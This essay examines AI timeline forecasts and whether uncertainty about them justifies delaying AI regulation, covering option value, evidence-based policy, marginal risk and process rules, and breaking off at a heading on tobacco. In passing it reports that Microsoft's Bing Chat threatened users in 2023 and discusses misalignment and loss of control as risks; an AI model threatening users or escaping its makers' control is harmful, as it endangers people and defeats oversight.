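# Forecast uncertainty as a reason for delaying policy on advanced AI

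## AI timeline forecasts and the argument from uncertainty

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and forecasts of its arrival depend on which one is used. Researchers, professional forecasters and online crowds publish timeline forecasts, which estimate when AI will reach AGI or some other stated level of capability or effect. Their central dates now range from 2027 to the end of the century. Opponents of early legislation often cite that range as a reason to wait. They argue that a parliament has little to legislate on if the people who study the question cannot agree on the decade. The argument from uncertainty is this inference from "we do not know when, or whether" to "we should not act yet". Its strength depends partly on what the forecasters disagree about.

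### What the forecasters expect

Four sets of forecasts cover most of the range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, together with those of "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record. AI Impacts, a research group, has polled authors from leading machine-learning venues since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026; the figures here come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Metaculus is a website that pools forecasts from anyone who enters one. The AI Futures Project, a small team best known for its AI 2027 scenario, revises its dates every few months. Its most recent revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), moved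 them sharply earlier.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate | Date and condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Commercial AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Experts: median 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065). Superforecasters: median 2047 | April–May 2026; assumes that it happens before 2100 |
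| AI Impacts survey, from Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people ("high-level machine intelligence") | 50% by 2042 | Answers from December 2024; the series assumes that science continues undisrupted |
| AI Impacts survey, from Portfolio | All occupations can be automated | 50% by 2098 | As above |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI: one system that passes a set of tests at about the level of a college graduate | September 2027 (middle half: September 2026 to November 2029) | Mid- to late 2026 |
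| Metaculus | "First general AI system", with harder tests | November 2030 | As above |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 | November 2026; assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | As above |

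The 2050 in the first row is a median conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median panellist puts the chance of that at 80%. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are rough because a product of group medians is not itself a group median. Without the condition, the panel's even-odds date falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The forecasts are also for when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after someone builds it.

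The AI Impacts figures were more than eighteen months old when they were published. One in ten of the invited researchers replied, and those who work at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. With those caveats, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier with each round, from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest.

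Other forecasts have moved in both directions, so an estimate given to a legislator can go out of date within months. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's previous model had. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In about June 2026, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was June 2028, nine months later than the figure in the table.

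### Why the dates differ

A good part of the spread comes from differing definitions. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes the weaker Metaculus milestone as requiring a single system that can, among other things, do the mathematics section of a US college-entrance exam from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of an old video game. The stronger milestone includes a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify the machine, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site. Both milestones fall far short of the one the Forecasting Research Institute asked about, which requires AI to beat senior professionals in every office occupation at a competitive price. A forecaster could consistently accept 2027 for the weaker Metaculus milestone and 2050 for the Institute's.

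But definitions do not explain everything, and the AI Impacts survey contains the oddest evidence of this. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could still resist automation. Yet the respondents put the second milestone 56 years after the first. The survey's authors do not know why the gap is so large. Part of it may come from wording, since people picture different things when a question mentions "tasks" and when it mentions "occupations". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, report that framing alone can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years under one and the same definition. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, under the direction of the human researchers, who checked it.)

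Forecasters also use different models of how technology advances. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of possible paths beyond human-level AI, describes two. One extends the past decade's growth in computing power and investment into the next, which the survey says leads to forecasts that sound like science fiction. The other, from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a "normal technology" whose effects may be profound but no larger than those of the internet, and slow enough for societies to adapt.

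Even among people who extrapolate, forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. In May 2026 the best 80% horizon was about three hours. Suppose that automating coding takes a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, which is a little over nine doublings away. At a steady four months per doubling, the figure Kokotajlo used in April, reaching it would take just over three years. If each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, it would take about two years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will accelerate in this way, and that nobody is sure what horizon would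 correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

Forecasters can also disagree when they share a definition and data. METR estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (METR's evaluators would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this as the largest reason to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of that size by November. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the same report and put the chance of reaching the same milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. These two views are relatively close for this debate. Sarma and colleagues find wider gaps between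 people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data.

The energy analyst and writer Ramez Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI. He argues that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, which evaluators choose partly because a machine can score them. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not published anything as detailed, whereas Lifland and colleagues rely most heavily on an estimate about Anthropic. The two camps are therefore partly describing different companies, and neither has yet refuted the other. Comparable figures from all three companies would probably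 narrow the disagreement more than further modelling would. Lifland and colleagues also published in haste and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

Disagreement between experts is only part of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the founding paper of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, found that it made up roughly half of the total variation across all questions. The other half was each expert's own uncertainty, so policymakers would still face a wide range of possible outcomes even if the experts resolved all their disagreements.

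AI researchers can disagree widely about AGI even on a single definition. Cybernews surveyed 103 of them in early October 2026, and according to the Romanian outlet Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% thought that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought that nobody could build it. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions, but the researchers surveyed disagreed even about whether AGI had already arrived.

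No AGI forecast has resolved in a way that would show who has been right. The closest thing to a track record is the Metaculus crowd's forecast for weakly general AI, and it is discouraging. The predicted date was 2050 in early 2020, later October 2042, and then January 2026 when The Decoder wrote about it. That month passed with the question still open. One missed median proves little, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's median date will be too early half the time, but the size of the swings suggests that the crowd had little evidence to go on.

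Short-range forecasts have a better record. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the project's 2025 exercise were about right on benchmark scores and too low on company revenue. The Forecasting Research Institute panel expected the best 80% time horizon to reach between three and four hours by the end of 2026; a model had already passed three hours by 8 May. It is unknown whether this skill carries over to forecasting AGI dates. The 2025 participants' median forecast for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Their success with benchmarks supports that date only if benchmarks track real work, which Naam denies.

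### The argument and its premises

Set out in full, the argument from uncertainty needs more than the fact of disagreement:

1. Nobody knows when AI will reach the capability threshold (the level of ability at which a risk or a decision changes) that would make a given measure necessary, or whether it ever will.
2. The measure has costs now, and if its authors misjudge the technology it may be the wrong measure.
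3. Better evidence will arrive while there is still time to act on it.
4. So it is better not to adopt the measure yet.

The forecasts above support the first premise about as well as any evidence could, but that premise alone does not establish whether to delay policy. A person who does not know when a flood will come has no more reason to postpone building a dyke than to build it. The argument therefore depends on the second and third premises. The third is in tension with the first, because being confident that there will be time requires being fairly confident that the threshold is not close. A defender of waiting can reply that no date is needed if the approach of the threshold is visible and the response is quick. That may be true of some measures, depending on their lead time, which is the time between deciding on a measure and having it in working order.

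The first premise also treats several kinds of uncertainty as one, though they bear on different decisions. Uncertainty about *when* AGI will arrive affects scheduling. A testing institute that takes three years to staff would be too late for a threshold reached in 2027 but well in time for one reached in 2050. Uncertainty about *whether* AGI will arrive matters for measures that are useless without it, and experts are much less divided on this than on dates. The median panellist gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and only a handful of respondents to the Cybernews poll answered "never".

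A worse possible outcome can justify more burdensome precautions. In the AI Impacts survey, as Portfolio reports it, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. Nobody can check these judgements against past frequencies, because such an event has no precedent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected estimates from 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts thought that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 listed risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant either more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, which are not equally severe, so the result is less alarming than it first looks. But the list includes false information and cyberattacks, and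 a government can decide what to do about those without knowing when AGI will arrive.

Doubt about *what would help* affects which policy to choose. Someone could be sure that dangerous systems will exist within two years and still not know whether licences, audits or liability rules would make them safer. Sarma and colleagues make a related point about forecasts: an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. This kind of doubt is probably the strongest reason for delay, but it justifies delaying only the rule in question, not the work of finding out which rules are effective. A wide spread of AGI dates is not evidence for this kind of doubt. Two officials who agree on all four questions can also reach different decisions, because one will accept more risk than the other for the sake of innovation.

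### The evidence dilemma and its ancestor

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by over a hundred experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. This dilemma would remain even if everyone were honest and well informed, because the technology changes faster than evidence about it accumulates.

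David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an older form of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can easily change its course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, firms, infrastructure and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Since decision-makers would always be partly ignorant, Collingridge wanted them to prefer choices whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily, rather than concluding that society should wait or rush.

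Collingridge's dilemma was about a technology becoming entrenched. He thought early control was easy but had to be exercised without knowing the technology's effects. The Safety Report adds the danger that a rule becomes entrenched, since a statute that names a computing threshold or a type of model can outlive its usefulness and still be hard to repeal. This danger is greater for some measures than for others, because a duty to report incidents is easier to amend than a ban around which an industry has reorganised itself. Timeline forecasts are relevant to both dilemmas because they are estimates of how long the early stage, when control is easy but knowledge is limited, will last. Current forecasts allow for anything from months to decades.

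People who accept that timeline forecasts are uncertain still disagree about what to do. Some would postpone costly rules that are hard to reverse, because waiting keeps better options open until more is known. Others distrust uncertainty as a reason for delay, because tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used real gaps in knowledge to put off regulation long after the evidence was good enough to act on. A third group would act earlier because the range of forecast dates is wide enough to include some only a year or two away, and many protective measures take longer than that to build.

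## The case for waiting until the evidence is better

The people who argue most carefully for waiting support some measures now, but want better evidence before governments adopt rules that are costly and hard to undo. This version of the argument from uncertainty relies on claims about how little a forecast can justify and how much damage a mistaken rule can do. It does not require AGI to be far away.

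### A high standard for costly rules

In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, seventeen academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks behind it "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They feared that major legislation would do more harm than good if legislators did not understand the risks it was meant to address. But they also thought that much more powerful and dangerous models would probably appear soon, and they wanted an early-warning system as quickly as possible, with laboratory tests and reports of misuse after release.

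Bommasani and colleagues did not define "highly committal" or say how much evidence would be enough, so two people who accept their standard could still disagree about any bill. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make a similar complaint about the milestones at the end of Bommasani and colleagues' paper, which include a taxonomy of risks and a blueprint matching policy responses to conditions. They find the milestones easy to agree with but too vague to tell when they have been met. A public database of AI risks arguably met the taxonomy milestone before the paper came out. With a standard this loose, opponents of a bill can always ask for more evidence, whatever Bommasani and colleagues intended. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, observed that many of the people calling for "evidence-based" policy doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe,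 and that the subtext was to leave such risks alone until more was known.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend studying the "marginal risk" of AI models, which is the additional risk they pose compared with existing technologies such as search engines. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only information that a search engine would also give, its marginal risk in that respect is close to zero.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that the United States should depart from its existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". He defined marginal risk more narrowly than Bommasani and colleagues, as a new class of risk that calls for a fundamental change in policy. His example was the early internet, which brought self-spreading worms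 and made the countries that relied most on computers the most vulnerable. If AI made an ordinary kind of fraud ten times cheaper, Bommasani and colleagues would count that as a large marginal risk, but Casado could count none, because fraud is an old problem and the law already forbids it.

Casado supported his position with two false alarms. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, yet companies had since used far more powerful models for years with, in his view, minimal effect on security threats. He also said he had seen no meaningful example of deepfakes skewing the 2024 US presidential election. These cases are good evidence that people can overestimate the danger of a new model, but weaker evidence about models more capable than those of December 2024, when he wrote. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions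 before the launch that destroyed it, and that this record led engineers to neglect warnings.

Casado also has a financial interest in the outcome. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" he said, according to Fortune (2024), adding that he should have a voice in the debate but not lead it. His firm, a16z, has since kept to the same position. In *How Should AI Be Regulated*, it says agencies should first enforce existing criminal, civil-rights, consumer-protection and antitrust laws against people who break them with AI. It would accept new laws where existing ones fall short, provided the new laws clearly define the marginal risk.

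Outsiders have difficulty measuring marginal risk because companies hold much of the evidence. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant, sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. A government that relies on companies to volunteer such evidence could wait a long time for it.

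### Whether probabilities can replace evidence

Direct evidence of a catastrophe may come too late to be useful, so advocates of early action often cite probabilities instead, such as AI researchers' estimates of the chance of human extinction. If those estimates were sound, they could justify a great deal of precaution. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on such figures.

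One argument for waiting begins with a principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who forbids companies to release their models openly has to justify the loss to everyone who would have benefited, whereas someone who offers odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation. A probability can support a ban like this only if the forecaster can explain to a sceptic where it came from.

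Most risk estimates come from past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, who form a "reference class", and its estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which class it chooses. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, the main things forecasters are unsure about.

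Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of larger ones. Researchers can then use physical models and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. AI has no comparable theory, and its outcome depends on both technical progress and how people govern it. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that AGI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach far shakier than the asteroid models, and it does not cover whether people would lose control of AGI.

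Without past cases or a theory, forecasters rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, with the middle half of answers between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less.

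Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why forecasters' track records cannot settle disputes about very small risks. Suppose that forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same, but never gives a probability below ε, set at 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F does better on only about one event in a hundred. Under the logarithmic score, which is based on the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, F's average advantage across all events is of the order of ε². Chance makes the average over N forecasts vary by about √(0.1/N), so F's advantage becomes detectable only when N is of the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the advantage shrinks to about ε³ and the required number rises to 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

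By the same formulas, larger exaggerations can be detected with far fewer forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, it would take on the order of ten thousand forecasts to detect a forecaster who never went below 10%. The argument is therefore strongest against someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million, and much weaker against someone who habitually says 10%. Even when exaggeration can be detected, accuracy about elections or benchmark scores might not carry over to extinction.

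Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also pushes estimates up, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who exaggerates a tiny risk is barely penalized. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but find those less persuasive.

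Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that officials give the numbers too much weight or misread them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%, about a thousand times the figure that they would call optimistic. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. An official who read only the question's title would have concluded that human-level AI was almost certain within sixteen years, but the question was about performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition was too weak for the forecast to mean much for policy. They think forecasts of AI's effects on jobs or military spending could help governments, although such effects are hard to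 define precisely.

One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or, as they also claim, likely to increase the danger. Their essay partly answers this by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That argument addresses legitimacy but not the size of the risk, and a government that leaves AI unrestricted is still acting as though the risk were small enough to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are useful even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed but added that the policies should also be useful if the risk is high, which is a harder test for a policy of avoiding restrictions.

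### The option value of waiting

Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor compare two kinds of risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. But if an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war at 10%, more observation is unlikely to settle it, because the number mostly reflects how unpredictable events are. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, is more like the asteroid, because research could show whether the risk is real at all.

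In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied when the prospect of learning justifies delay. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. Suppose a government must decide whether to develop a wilderness. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how much people will come to value the land in its natural state. If the government leaves the land alone, it can still develop it later. Leaving it alone therefore has an additional value whenever the government expects to learn more, even if the government is indifferent to risk. The project should go ahead only if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs by more than that additional value.

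In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD calls the option value of waiting "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only when there is uncertainty, the commitment is irreversible, and waiting offers a chance to learn more.

A defender of waiting can argue that some laws are hard to reverse. A licensing system for AI developers, for example, would create an agency, and companies that had paid for licences would have reason to oppose repealing the system. If legislators postpone it, they lose whatever protection it would have provided, but they can adopt a better version once they know more. The case for delay is stronger when legislators expect to learn more and when the system would be harder to dismantle.

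However, the same reasoning supports restriction when the harm cannot be undone. According to the abstract, Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy in such cases would generally involve "some restriction of the activity". In their example, the developer's choice was irreversible, and restricting it kept the options open. An AI company makes a comparable choice when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because nobody can recall the copies. A government that restricts the release can lift the restriction if it learns that the model is harmless, but it cannot undo a release if it learns that the model is dangerous. The OECD notes that both the costs and the benefits of policy can be irreversible, so the theory supports neither side until someone has compared the consequences of an unnecessary restriction with those of a harmful release.

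Restrictions are sometimes easier to reverse than their critics fear. The US government once limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Kapoor and Narayanan recount this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) as a warning, since encryption later became the basis of online banking and commerce. But court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, so the mistake, though harmful, was not permanent. Human extinction would be permanent, although Kapoor and Narayanan would say that nobody has shown how likely it is.

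The theory also has limits. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but can fail when people are unwilling to shift consumption between the present and the future. In that case, the loss of a benefit today may outweigh the value of flexibility. Option value is therefore one consideration to weigh against others, not a general rule in favour of either delay or restriction.

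A wide range of forecast dates for AGI also does not show that waiting is worthwhile, because legislators cannot infer from it whether they will learn enough in time. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI, shares the aim of keeping options open but argues that governments would lose options if they waited for very powerful AI to exist, because they will need years to build the institutions that could govern it. On this view, a government can reasonably postpone a decision about which models to restrict, but it has to start hiring the people who could advise it.

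### What premature rules could cost

Critics of early rules say the rules would strengthen the largest companies. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at a16z, makes this argument in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. His firm invests in start-ups and would benefit from lighter rules, but the argument is plausible because a company with hundreds of lawyers can absorb a fixed compliance cost more easily than one with five employees. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting companies below a certain size or models below a certain cost, which would leave the burden mainly on the largest companies.

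Exemptions would not address Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models, export controls and bans on openly released weights. If only a few companies may offer powerful models, many products will depend on the same ones, and an attacker who finds a flaw in a model can exploit it in all of them. Computer worms spread in the 2000s because many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Independent safety research would also suffer, because only those companies' employees would have full access to the most advanced systems. A defence that relies on keeping models scarce also fails immediately if someone steals the weights.

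Kapoor and Narayanan also expect such policies to become more demanding over time. In their 2026 essay, they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If that is right, export controls can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months. For a longer delay, governments would have to restrict open models and even paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop. A supporter could reply that a few months are valuable if defenders use them to repair vulnerable systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this argument for testing before release, which they say could give defenders more time if done well.

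Laws can also fix categories in place before anyone knows which ones make sense. A law might classify insurance or hiring as "high-risk", although AI tasks in those fields range from deciding who gets a job to reading text from a scanned form. It might hold the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for risks that depend entirely on how a customer uses it. Or it might distinguish only between automated and human decisions, which would discourage companies from trying new forms of partial oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor offer these as reasons for flexible drafting, and say they are not arguments against regulation.

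Concern about the distant future may also draw attention away from present harms. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this case and recommends dismissing low-confidence, long-range forecasts. How much the two sets of problems compete depends on the measure. Inspectors who spend all their time on extinction scenarios cannot investigate discrimination, but a duty to report incidents could bring both scams and loss of control to light. This objection is a reason to act on present harms, so it does not support a general delay. In a review of Narayanan and Kapoor's work, Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws on existing problems such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs.

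### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience as an alternative to restricting AI. This means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They agree with the scholars Marchant and Stevens that precaution and advance risk analysis are poorly suited to AI, because people can seldom identify a system's risks before it is in use. They therefore want governments to strengthen the press and the labour market, fund research on risks, hire technical experts and require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems. They also recommend early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory reports of harmful incidents. They call these "no regret" measures, because the policies would help whether or not AI turns out to be as dangerous as some people fear.

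Some of their other recommendations are riskier. They would cautiously promote open models and competition so that defenders everywhere have good tools. They concede that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and want governments to be ready to change course. But no government can withdraw an open model after its release. By the logic of option value, promoting open models should meet a higher standard than funding research or protecting whistleblowers.

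Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of AI's economic effects but thought its dangers called for "extraordinary" government action. They propose three signs that a measure is extraordinary: it restricts people because of harms that have not yet occurred, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses the normal legislative process. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification should be. They consider voluntary testing before release a mild measure and a licensing regime for models a severe one. They would rather have governments guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who do not use AI.

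*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the reasoning behind this programme. Narayanan and Kapoor infer from the gradual arrival of AI's effects that it resembles earlier technologies, but the post argues that the effects may be gradual only at first. It still accepts that their policy conclusions may be right, because attackers will use AI regardless and defenders must keep up.

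In practice, governments have not done what the programme requires. Resilience depends on legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is bad at all this. By May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, where the opposing camps agree. They also think that government help with cybersecurity might have reduced the damage in the early internet years, when fifteen-year-olds could take down major websites. A government that rejects restrictions and also neglects resilience is not following their advice, even if it quotes their objections to restriction.

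### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues accept part of the case for waiting. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. They think that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. But they also think that the less a government knows, the more it needs process regulation that makes companies record and share information.

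Better evidence may not arrive if governments wait, because companies have a reason not to create it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use an engineer's email in court. If the law doesn't require companies to investigate and document risks, a company that does so may face more liability than one that never looks. Governments that waited would then have little more evidence than they have now, and any new evidence would be whatever companies chose to publish.

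"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes fifteen measures that do not depend on any particular view of AI risk. Governments would set up institutes to study AI, and developers would register their most advanced systems, including those they use only internally. Developers would also assess the risks, have independent assessors do the same, and report serious incidents. Other measures protect whistleblowers and let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors.

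Advocates of a high evidentiary standard already support much of this. Bommasani and colleagues favoured incident reports and thought a registry of capable models might help, though they wanted more study of which models to cover and how much to disclose. In July 2025 all seventeen of them, with three new co-authors, went further and asked governments to encourage testing before release, require major companies to disclose their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also warned that people had used "evidence-based policy" to justify inaction, including on tobacco and climate change. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which duties are light enough to impose now.

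Casper and colleagues say that process rules are usually far less burdensome than substantive ones, but they give no compliance costs. Their main evidence is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding practices, such as risk assessments. This shows that three of the largest developers expected to be able to afford these practices. Critics such as Perault worry about smaller companies that train advanced models, and the commitments are little evidence of whether those companies could afford them too.

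The burden also varies greatly between measures. Registering a model or documenting its intended uses should take little work. An independent risk assessment takes more, since outsiders need access to the system and time to test it. A duty to monitor how people use a model may be manageable for a company that runs it on its own servers, but very hard for one that has published the weights and cannot see what others do with them. Unless legislators adapted the duty for such companies, it could discourage open models almost as effectively as a ban.

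Liability could be the largest cost of a documentation rule. Casper and colleagues expect documentation to improve safety partly because the public and the courts could examine it, so companies would compete to have better records. The rule works by making carelessness expensive, so its burden includes lawsuits and settlements as well as paperwork. That may be a good reason to adopt it, but it makes the claim that the burden is small less convincing for documentation than for registration.

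Thresholds can keep most companies out of scope, but they are crude. Bommasani and colleagues said in 2024 that no solid evidence supported the computing thresholds in US and European rules. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power and cost can be poor indicators of risk. They reply that a mistake in a registration rule would only give some companies unnecessary paperwork, whereas a mistake in a ban could keep a useful product off the market. An imperfect threshold may therefore be good enough for registration but not for a ban.

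Opponents also worry that process rules will lead to substantive ones. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, but only if officials find the information persuasive, and they do not think a democracy needs protection from information. This is a good answer if officials respond to what the reports contain, but it is less reassuring if a later government could easily use a registry built for monitoring to control releases without new evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan fear this kind of escalation. Legislators could guard against it by requiring a separate vote before anyone uses the registry to block a model.

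Better cost data would resolve part of this dispute. By Casper and colleagues' count, the European Union had fully enacted nine of the fifteen measures by February 2025, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. European companies' spending on compliance, broken down by measure and company size, would show which duties are as light as Casper and colleagues believe.

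## Uncertainty as a delaying tactic in tobacco, climate and AI policy

Another reason Casper and colleagues distrust calls for more evidence is that industries have made them in bad faith before. They describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which companies facing regulation promote doubt about a risk and then argue that nobody knows enough to act. Following the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, they find it in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Tobacco and climate are especially useful cases because lawsuits and archives have revealed some of the companies' internal records, so researchers can compare what the companies knew with what they told the public.

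### Tobacco companies and the demand for proof

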